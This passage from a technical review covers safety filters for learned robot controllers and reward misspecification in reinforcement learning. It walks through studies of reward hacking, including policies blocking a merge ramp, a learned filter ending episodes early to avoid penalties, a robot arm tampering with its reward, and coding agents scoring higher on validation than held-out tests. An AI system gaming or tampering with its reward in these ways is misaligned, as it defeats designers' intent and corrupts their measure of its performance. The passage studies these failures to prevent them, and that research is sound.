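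Robots usually have several actuators, and many combinations of commands may satisfy the condition. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the combination closest to the policy's proposal.

### How a filter inherits the faults

Every filter described so far calculates the edge of the safe set from a sensor reading and an assumed deceleration. As the earlier sections showed, if the reading is 2 m too long or the road is wet, a filter that brakes only at the last possible moment lets the car hit the obstacle. The barrier filter with α = 1 does better because it starts braking early, but on the wet road the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The commanded braking increases until, about 29 m from the obstacle, it exceeds the 4 m/s² that the tyres can provide. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when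 the real system deviates significantly from it.

Engineers can build in a margin. At 20 m/s, the car needs 50 m to stop if its braking is as weak as 4 m/s², and the filter must add 2 m in case the sensor reading is 2 m too long, so it must act at 52 m. On a dry road with an accurate sensor, the car then stops almost 19 m short of the obstacle. The barrier version with α = 1 would start to slow the car at 72 m.

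The usual objection to filters is that they reduce performance in exchange for safety. This objection is strongest for machines that work near their physical limits, where *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes the trade-off between performance and conservatism as specific to each task. But unlike a policy's hidden margin, the filter's margin is set by explicit numbers, here 2 m and 4 m/s², which engineers can measure and debate.

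The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that, besides correct optimisation, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback in case the optimisation fails.

### Filters that allow for measurement error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put a limit on sensor error into the barrier condition itself. If the estimated state differs from the true one by at most ε, the filter requires:

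(dh/dt from the estimate) − ε(A + B|u|) ≥ −αh

A and B describe how quickly the terms of the barrier condition change with the state. The larger they are, the more an estimation error matters. The term B|u| appears because the effect of an action may depend on the uncertain state, so a larger correction has a less certain effect. The paper proves that a controller that satisfies this condition keeps the true state in the safe set.

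If the car's gap is the only uncertain quantity, A equals α, B is zero, and the condition amounts to subtracting ε from the reading. With ε = 2 m and a reading of 45 m, the required braking rises from 2.5 to 3.1 m/s².

Dean and colleagues tested the standard and robust filters on a simulated Segway. When the measured tilt had a constant error of 0.2, only the robust filter kept the Segway inside its safe set. The result was the same when they replaced the direct measurement with a model that estimated position and tilt from camera images, trained on 800 labelled examples. The model's largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 the robust filter allowed for, so strictly the proof did not cover that run. Both tests compared single trajectories.

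The proof also requires a limit on the error in every state. Machine learning researchers usually report the average error, which can hide large errors in rare cases, as it can with learned rewards. Dean and colleagues show how many training examples each region needs to keep the filter usable. Regions where the system tolerates the least error need the most examples.

A single worst-case limit makes the filter cautious even when the sensors work well. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, use the state estimator's uncertainty instead. Their barrier function depends on the belief, and the filter keeps the risk of leaving the safe region below a chosen level δ. They demonstrated it on a quadrotor subject to disturbances and changing sensing conditions, with up to 1,000 control decisions per second.

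For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the barrier for the car at 20 m/s is:

h = μ − 33.3 − kσ

The factor k comes from the average outcome within the worst fraction δ of cases. For δ = 0.001 it is 3.37. The Kalman filter in the earlier example estimated a distance of 37 m with a typical error of 0.9 m. That leaves 3.7 m to spare where this barrier requires 3.0 m, so the car is just inside the safe set. (A plain limit of 0.1% on the probability of being too close would need only 3.09σ.)

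*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sensors whose error depends on the state, as it often does with learned vision systems. A range sensor that is wrong by up to 5% can be off by 2.5 m at a distance of 50 m but only 0.5 m at 10 m. A filter with one fixed error limit has to assume 2.5 m at every distance. In simulations of two simple vehicles, the extended filter was safer and less conservative than the original belief filter.

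A new reading can also shift the belief abruptly, so that a car that seemed a safe distance away turns out to be too close. Continuous control cannot prevent such a jump, and the method can only limit its probability by keeping an extra margin. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived a condition under which updates preserve safety even when the number of moving objects is unknown, and tested their filter in real underwater experiments, in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*.

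All belief barriers rely on the estimator's calculated uncertainty, so they add almost no margin for an unknown bias.

### Filters that allow for model error

Goodall's recovery-based shielding learns the system's dynamics while the controller trains. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to predict where the policy's next action would take the system and where the backup controller would then take it over the following steps. If the predicted states, allowing for their uncertainty, stay within the constraints and return to a region where the backup can keep the system, the policy acts, and otherwise the backup acts.

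The resulting guarantee limits the probability of failure over the whole run. If the chance of failing to recover at step t is at most εₜ, the chance of any failure during the run is at most the sum of these values. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, each step may contribute only 0.001%. Goodall reports no constraint violations on a suite of simulated control tasks.

The method does not need a full model in advance, but engineers must supply a linear backup controller and a region in which that controller provably keeps the system safe. The system must also start in that region. Engineers have standard ways to find such a controller and region for a pole balanced on a cart, but not for a running humanoid.

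A filter can also learn how strong the disturbances are. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small real drone through a steadily narrowing canyon, where air reflected from the walls pushed it around. Before each action, the filter calculated all positions the drone could reach and checked that none of them touched a wall and that the drone could return from any of them to its current position.

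The usual approach assumes the strongest possible disturbance throughout. Hadjiloizou and colleagues instead predicted the disturbance from recent flight data, and allowed for three standard deviations on either side of the prediction. The filter then rejected fewer of the policy's actions, so the policy got more practice without a loss of safety. This works for disturbances that change gradually, such as gusts of wind, but not for a sudden push from a person, which the recent data would not predict.

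Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter to avoid both failures and unfamiliar states, where predictions are uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by fitting several models to the same data and checking where the models disagree. As new data arrive, the models agree in more states and the filter becomes less restrictive. On a simulated cart-pole and a simulated walking robot, the method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe learning methods.

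### Robots without a usable model

Classical filters work best on systems that engineers can describe in a few equations. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that building a filter can be computationally hard for systems with many state variables and complex dynamics, and legged robots have both. Engineers can train a filter instead, but the final check on the controller's actions may then be another neural network that nobody can fully verify, which is the problem filters were meant to avoid.

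Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn a filter that can still be proved safe. Their filter has the structure of a small optimisation problem, like a conventional one, but reinforcement learning sets its parameters without a model of the system. After training, a separate calculation searches for the worst combination of safe state and proposed action. If even that combination leads to another safe state, the filter is safe for every policy.

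The calculation uses the matrices of a linear model, so the proof requires a model even though the training does not. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly, but the trained filter stops after a few steps, typically ten. The filter learns from a reward, which someone has to design. Yin and colleagues use a reward with five terms. They added two of these partly to prevent a form of reward hacking in which the filter ends episodes early, which would reduce its future penalties.

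*FAITH* is designed for complex robots but does not provide a safety proof. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints, which had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering a protected region, such as the space around a person. One network estimates the worst violation that will follow an action even if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A second network, the filter, uses these estimates to change the task policy's proposed action as little as necessary. The task policy trains with the filter switched on, so it learns to work within the filter's limits.

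When no action is safe, a conventional filter has no solution, but FAITH's filter looks for the action with the smallest predicted violation. After a hard push, for example, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected region.

The table gives results for 4,096 simulated runs of each task. The hand-designed barrier filter treats the whole robot as a disc moving across the floor, and its gain corresponds to α.

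| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, after a push | Return, after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Barrier, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return in the walking task and had two unsafe runs. The crude barrier with a gain of 1 had twelve unsafe runs and earned nearly the same return, so the lack of a detailed model did little harm there. After a push, FAITH led the best barrier by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, but FAITH's average violation was the smallest in the runs where every method failed.

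The learned filter's safety also depends on how heavily training penalises unsafe actions. In a simpler task, with one position and one speed to control, FAITH was safe in every run with the maximum penalty, in 99.99% of runs with half that penalty, and in 0.01% with a quarter of it. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee, and they do not report failure rates for their demonstrations on a real G1.

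### Whether to remove the filter after training

A policy trained with a filter may learn to avoid the actions that trigger it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) propose using the filter only in training and running the finished policy without it. During training, a barrier filter corrects each unsafe action before the simulated robot carries it out. The reward function also penalises the policy when its proposed action violates the barrier condition, and the penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions.

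They compared four ways of training in a task where a simulated point robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 1,000 random test layouts.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
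| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Training with the filter alone produced a policy that depended on it. When the filter was removed, this policy did worse than one trained without a filter, because training had not penalised its unsafe proposals. Adding the safety reward solved most of this problem. But for a policy that will run unfiltered, most of the benefit seems to come from the reward, because the first two rows differ by only eight runs in a thousand. With random disturbances to the robot's motion, the difference was larger (91.7% against 87.6%).

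The same table is also the strongest evidence for keeping the filter. Removing it from the best policy raised failures from 10 to 73 per thousand.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for removing the filter on humanoids: these robots have little computing time to spare, and noisy state estimates make an explicit filter unreliable, whereas a policy can learn to choose safe actions from noisy observations. The first reason hardly applies to their own filter, which has a single constraint and needs only a few multiplications, although a filter covering every joint and limb would need much more computation. The second reason is stronger, because a barrier filter acts directly on the state estimate.

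In the paper's experiments on a real G1, the robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed 0.3 m steps on which a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. These experiments do not settle the question, because the paper reports no failure rates for the real robot and no comparison with the filter switched on.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) use a recovery policy that takes control whenever a legged robot leaves a region around its normal posture. They assume that this policy remains active after training. In simulation, it reduced falls during training by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with standard PPO, depending on the robot. On the four-legged Ant, however, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall.

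Removing the filter also removes the main reason for having one, because safety then depends on the trained network again and engineers have to re-establish it after every round of training. The filter can be used together with Yang and colleagues' training method, and that combination worked best in their own test. The case for removal is strongest when the state estimate is so poor that the filter would often intervene wrongly, but nobody has yet shown how poor the estimate has to be on a real robot.

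### The safe set as a human choice

A filter enforces the safe set that its designers defined. The braking car's safe set does not account for traffic behind it, so the filter would brake fully for an obstacle ahead even if a lorry were following closely. FAITH's designers defined safety as protecting people, so a run in which the robot crashes to the floor counts as safe if it stays out of the protected region. This definition is reasonable when the robot is next to a person, but a poor choice at the top of a staircase. Their tests also measured how far the robot entered the region, but not how hard it would have hit someone.

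One argument for filters is that a safe set is easier to get right than a reward. The designer lists the states the controller must never enter, without having to decide how many seconds of travel time are worth one collision, and several people can review a short list and object to it. This helps most with hazards that people can name and sensors can measure, such as contact with an obstacle. It helps much less with a passenger's fear or a patient's discomfort, because it is not obvious which states to forbid.

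A mistake in the safe set can also do more damage than the same mistake in a reward, because the filter overrides the policy. If the filter's map wrongly marks an empty lane as a wall, the filter will block a move into that lane, even if the policy has correctly chosen it to avoid an accident.

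## Whether more capable controllers make a flawed reward more dangerous

A reward or safe set stays as its designers wrote it, while the controllers trained on it improve with larger networks, longer training and better sensors. Researchers disagree about whether these improvements make a flaw in the reward matter less or more.

Some expect better learning to make small reward errors less harmful, because a weak learner may get stuck in some odd behaviour, while a strong one comes close to the best policy for a reward that is nearly right. This holds if the error is small everywhere. If the proxy reward is wrong by at most ε at every step, every policy's return is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the best policy under the proxy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

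The opposing view is that a more capable learner is more likely to reach the situations where the reward's error is large. A reward can be accurate in ordinary driving and badly wrong in a few situations that nobody foresaw. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) says that in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, which makes ε huge and the bound useless.

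### Nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test, using four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the epidemic task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

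For these tasks, the researchers wrote nine flawed rewards, each paired with a true reward. They trained policies on the flawed reward, scored them on the true one, and repeated this with networks of different sizes. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
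| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
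| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. Above a certain network size, the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. This was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results, so the paper also proposes a benchmark for detecting such policies.

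Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases. In the other five, the reward measured the wrong thing or only part of the road, and four did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but these fit the idea that when a controller learns better, slightly wrong weights are less of a problem than a wrong measure.

### A stopped car, an early lockdown and an expensive treatment

In the merging task, cars on a ramp have to join a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Pan and colleagues found that policies with small networks merged the self-driving car and slowed the other cars slightly, while policies with large networks stopped it on the ramp.

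Suppose 20 cars drive along the highway at 20 m/s and one waits on the ramp. If it merges and everyone slows to 18 m/s, the average speed is 18 m/s. If it stays stopped, the average is 20 × 20/21, or about 19 m/s. The stopped car never finishes its journey, but its speed is only one of the 21 being averaged. With these numbers, stopping scores higher on the proxy whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than about 1 m/s.

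Stopping is hardly a complicated behaviour, so a small network could presumably represent it. Larger networks may simply have been better at finding it.

In the epidemic task, the proxy covers public health and the economy but leaves out political cost. The policies with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they did very well on both of the proxy's criteria. But they imposed strict rules while few people were visibly ill, which the true reward penalizes as a political cost.

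The insulin policy was trained on a measure of health risk, but the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided emergency visits saved. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit covers the cost of about 4,200 extra units.

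The experiments show that greater capability can lower the true reward, but none of these results is a safety failure in the ordinary sense of injuring people. The stopped car performs badly on the true reward, which concerns delay, although on a real ramp another driver might run into it. The epidemic policy kept intensive-care use low, and the insulin policy made the patient safer.

Laidlaw and colleagues later swapped the two rewards in the glucose task, so that the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin and the true reward measured the patient's health. Training on this proxy alone produced a health score about eight times worse than a conventional treatment policy's, which would be a serious safety failure with a real patient.

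### Longer training, finer control and better observations

Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one task. In Riverraid, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table lists this flaw as harmless, presumably because larger networks did not lower the true reward.

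In the traffic task, each acceleration command was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.

The third test is the most relevant to the dispute over which fault to tackle first. In the epidemic task, the policy sees test results instead of the true number of infections, so testing more people at random gives it better observations. With more testing, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly, so reducing sensor noise can make reward hacking worse.

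The effect was small and comes from one task and one flawed reward. But the braking car, whose reward gives nothing for stopping early, shows how the same effect could remove a safety margin. Suppose the range reading can be up to 2 m too long during training, and the penalty for contact is very large. The policy then learns to brake at a reading of 35.3 m to allow for that error, so the car stops with 2 m to spare when the reading is exact. With a perfect sensor, the policy learns to brake at 33.3 m and the car stops right at the obstacle, so any loss of grip causes a collision.

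### Hacking despite a strong correlation

Checking that a proxy rises and falls with the true reward does not reliably catch bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs each of a policy from very early in training and the policy with the highest proxy reward. Hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation was lower for the trained policy than for the early one, but still high.

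The correlation is somewhat informative. The paper's appendix shows that the most highly correlated pairs produced no hacking, and that average speed in the merging task, the only proxy with a negative correlation, produced the most. A near-perfect correlation is therefore somewhat reassuring to a designer, but a merely good one is not.

### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction.

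A two-coordinate example shows how continuing to optimise a proxy can lower the true reward. Suppose the true reward is x, the proxy is x + y, and the possible policies satisfy x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 2x + y ≤ 3. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves diagonally until it reaches the boundary at (1, 1), which raises the proxy to 2 and the true reward to 1. Training can then raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary towards (0, 3), where the proxy is 3 but the true reward is back to 0.

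The same picture explains why the best policy can change suddenly. A small turn in the reward's direction usually leaves the same corner optimal, but at a critical angle the best policy jumps to another corner. Small reward errors are therefore less likely to do harm than large ones, as the optimistic side expects, but the harm doesn't grow smoothly with the error.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many small artificial worlds with random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 results. They also derived a rule for stopping training early, given a limit on how far the proxy reward's direction can differ from the true reward's. The rule prevented every such fall but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of world.

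### How far the results carry over to real controllers

Pan and colleagues built their proxies to be flawed, so finding harm in five of nine cases doesn't show how often working engineers write harmful rewards. They ran every experiment in simulation. Their networks were also small, and the one they treated as trustworthy in the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. The small size matters less for control than for other uses of AI, since networks for robots are often small too.

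In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, for example, Bora (2026) trained a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units to control a simulated humanoid. The reward for matching a commanded speed followed a bell curve, which was exp(−v²/0.25) at speed v when the command was to stand still. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so creeping forward at 0.05 m/s still earns 99% of this reward, and 0.2 m/s earns 85%. If creeping makes balancing even slightly easier, the policy with the highest total reward will creep. The robot did creep forward, and more accurate optimisation cannot remove such a drift, because drifting earns more reward than standing still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

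In another of Bora's tests, the reward lacked a term for the waist joint. The waist stayed at its 45° limit on every step, yet the policy logged a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fewer falls (2.8% of cases against 5.3%). Both examples come from a single robot design and training history, with no comparison between weaker and stronger learners.

Some reward flaws have no effect until a controller finds them by chance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that can tamper with its reward by staying in a certain region. Random movement hardly ever reveals this, but a standard algorithm consistently discovered it when the arm's target happened to lie inside the region during one of the training episodes. Longer training exposes a controller to more of these coincidences.

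Evidence from coding agents partly supports the view that greater capability makes a flawed reward less dangerous. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on validation tests with their scores on held-out tests. The gap was smaller for more capable models but did not vanish, and it grew with the length of the program. The result may differ from that of the merging task because a capable coding model can reach the top score by writing a correct program, which passes both sets of tests. In the merging task, a policy can reach the top score only by blocking the ramp.

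Few comparable measurements exist for robots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring robot behaviour, describes as "largely undeveloped" the question of how far a policy can train against a learned score before the score stops tracking the task. Stronger optimisers are now available for testing this. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that PromptPO, which uses a language model to optimise the policy, substantially outperformed the best policy found by reinforcement learning in the traffic and glucose tasks.

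### Staying close to a trusted policy

If strong optimisation of a flawed reward is dangerous, designers can limit the optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the new policy close to a trusted one that behaves acceptably but not optimally, such as a model of ordinary human driving.

They define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that this trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. Average speed qualifies as a reasonable proxy because fast traffic goes with short commutes when people drive normally. The negative correlation that Pan and colleagues found came from policies in training, where fast traffic no longer went with short commutes.

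To measure closeness, the method compares how much of its time each policy spends in each state taking each action. This share, with later steps counting for less, is the policy's occupancy, μ. The distance between the new and the trusted policy is:

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_trusted)² / μ_trusted

Training then solves:

maximise J(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here J(π) is the average proxy reward per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy.

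If a trusted driving policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped on a ramp and r = 0.8, the penalty is 0.17σ for a policy that spends 1% of its time there and 9.5σ for one that spends half its time there. The penalty is infinite for doing anything the trusted policy never does.

The formula for λ comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that does not. If the proxy is scaled to have a variance of 1 under the trusted policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under that policy. A new policy can raise the remainder's average only by visiting different states, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this rise to √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward. A policy that scores higher than the trusted one after the penalty therefore also earns more true reward.

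Language model developers commonly use a simpler penalty, which compares the two policies' actions in each state. In a long control task, this penalty can be small even when the policy is dangerous. For example, an insulin policy might give only slightly less than the trusted dose every five minutes, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy reveals this drift because occupancy includes the states the patient ends up in.

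The table shows the true reward in three of the tasks, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty weight tested. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
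| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task it achieved only 11%, so most of the possible improvement required behaviour that the penalty discouraged.

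### Choosing the penalty and the trusted policy

The penalty's weight has to be roughly right. In the traffic task, a weight of 0.00001 left the score at −54, and quadrupling the weight raised it to −1.15. Too heavy a penalty can also do harm. At the heaviest weight tested in the glucose task, the policy scored −113, well below the trusted policy. The theorem rules out such a result under exact optimisation, so the cause is probably the approximations in training, which include a neural network that estimates the occupancy ratio.

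In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight by measuring the true reward, which a designer cannot do in practice. Liu and colleagues also found that the estimating network had too little training, so policies still visited states that the trusted policy never reached.

Their own method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation r, which the designer still has to guess. With a standardised proxy, this changes the penalty's strength from √(1 − r²) to √(1 − r²)/r. For r = 0.3, the value they used for traffic, the strength rises from 0.95 to 3.2, although the distance it multiplies is slightly smaller. Their policies had better worst-case scores and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

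The trusted policy can also be a weak point. In the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks, it was a network trained to imitate other controllers or past decisions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses the kind of penalty used for language models and shows that staying close to an imitation does not guarantee staying close to the original. In unfamiliar situations, a well-calibrated imitator has to be unsure what the original would do, so the new policy can stay close to the imitator while doing things the original never would.

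Staying close to a trusted policy helps little if that policy is poor. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead compare the trusted policy's runs with those of a policy trained on the proxy reward. Their method collects preferences between the two sets of runs, learns a correction that mainly lowers the proxy reward where it was too high, and then repeats the process. In the same traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks, this matched or beat the alternatives they tested, including penalties for leaving the trusted policy, even when the trusted policy was random. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, and people's preferences would be less consistent.

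Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the repaired rewards still worked under stronger optimisation. In the traffic and epidemic tasks, longer training gave the same or better true reward. In the glucose task, training for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse. A designer who plans to train further on a repaired reward would therefore need to collect new comparisons during that training.

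## Whether to train for typical conditions or for the worst case

The method of Liu, Sun and Zheng trains a policy against the worst possible true reward consistent with what the designer knows. Researchers disagree about whether to train against the worst case for uncertain dynamics too.

Domain randomization, which trains one policy on many simulated versions of a machine, is simple and works on real robots. But it controls only the average level of safety violations across those versions, so a policy can stay within its overall limit and still be dangerous in one of them. Worst-case methods limit violations in every version within a stated set. This guarantee is stronger but hard to compute for complex machines, and a controller trained for the worst conditions may be slow and overly cautious in all others.

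### An average that hides a dangerous road

Suppose the braking car makes 90% of its approaches on dry roads and 10% on wet ones, and the budget is 10 collisions per 10,000 approaches. The table gives the collisions per 10,000 approaches for two policies.

| Policy | Dry road | Wet road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late | 1 | 80 | 8.9 |
| Brakes early | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |

The late-braking policy saves time and meets the collision budget on average, so domain randomization with that budget selects it. But on wet roads it has eight times as many collisions as the budget allows. A worst-case constraint applies the budget to each road separately and rules this policy out.

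The average is the right measure if a fleet actually drives on wet roads 10% of the time and its owner cares about the total number of accidents. But a small change in that percentage can change the result. If the fleet drives on wet roads 12% of the time, the late-braking policy exceeds the budget.

Often, however, the simulated versions represent uncertainty about a single machine. An engineer who doesn't know how strong a robot's motors are may think that one in ten of the possible values would be dangerous. The real motors have only one strength, so the robot is either safe in every run or dangerous in every run, and a good average across the simulated versions doesn't show that the real one is safe.

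### Robust decision processes

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave the worst-case approach its standard mathematical form. A robust decision process replaces the single distribution P(s′ | s, a) of an MDP with a set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions that the designer considers possible. The value of a policy is its lowest expected return under any dynamics in the set, and the designer looks for the policy that makes this lowest value as high as possible:

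maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

The value function then obeys a recursion like the ordinary one, with an extra minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E_p[R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

For example, suppose that braking now earns a certain 8 points, while waiting earns 10 points if the car stops in time and −90 if it doesn't. If the probability of a collision is p, the expected value of waiting is 10 − 100p. An ordinary MDP uses the best estimate of p. If that is 1.5%, waiting is valued at 8.5 points and the car waits. If the data allow any value from 0.5% to 4%, a robust MDP uses 4%, so waiting is valued at 6 points and the car brakes.

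According to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the idea dates from a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. One advance in the 2005 papers was to derive the set from data without making the calculation much longer. Nilim and El Ghaoui start from counts of observed transitions and include every distribution that makes those counts sufficiently likely. Finding the worst member of such a set reduces to a search over a single number, so robustness adds almost no computing time. If the set is instead a list of K scenarios, the computation grows by a factor of K, according to *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time even when they had only crudely guessed the amount of uncertainty.

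These calculations take little computation compared with solving the ordinary problem. But solving that problem requires visiting every state in a list, which is impossible for a humanoid robot, as it is in reachability analysis.

The recursion also assumes that the worst-case choice in one state and action doesn't restrict the choice in any other, which makes the worst case worse than reality. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind the 2005 paper, calls this assumption rectangularity. For the car, it allows a road that is dry when the car tests its brakes at 60 m and wet when it must brake at 35 m, so a policy with memory gains nothing from the test. Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity is not always appropriate.

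### Adversaries and risk measures

For systems with too many states to list, researchers approximate the inner minimum by training a second policy, the adversary, to choose harmful disturbances within a limit. The two policies train against each other, and the controller's robustness depends on how well the adversary learns to find such disturbances. Worst-case training can also reduce reward substantially, by 10% to 56% in the sensor-error tests described earlier.

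A safety budget complicates worst-case training because the dynamics that most reduce the reward may not be the ones that most increase the safety cost. Extra rolling resistance slows a car and lowers its reward, but also helps it stop. An adversary that only tries to reduce the reward might add resistance and never try a slippery road.

A risk measure is a compromise between the average and the worst case. A common one is the average over the worst fraction δ of conditions. It equals the worst average an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any condition by at most 1/δ. For the late-braking policy, δ = 1 gives the ordinary average of 8.9 collisions per 10,000 approaches. With δ = 0.5, the wet road counts for 20% instead of 10%, and the figure rises to 16.8. With δ = 0.1, only the wet road counts, and the figure is 80. The designer has to choose δ, but here even a mild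 choice such as 0.5 is enough to rule out the policy.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that worst-case and risk-sensitive methods produce overly conservative policies. Its own method adjusts the level of risk while the machine is in use.

### A bound on the real cost

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, try to keep the convenience of domain randomization while adding a guarantee. They start from a bound on how far the real cost of a policy can exceed its average simulated cost:

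C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γL/(1 − γ) · D

D is the reality gap in the dynamics, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. The Wasserstein distance measures this gap as the smallest average distance that the simulated next states would have to move to match the real distribution. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the error recurs at every step.

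With γ = 0.99, L = 2 and an error of 0.001 per step, the extra term is 0.99 × 2 × 0.001/0.01, or about 0.2. Its importance depends on the size of the budget. If the policy may spend 5 steps per run outside a permitted area, the extra term takes up about 4% of the budget. If the budget is a collision probability of 0.001, the extra term is about 200 times the whole budget, and the error per step would have to be below about 0.000005 for the term to fit.

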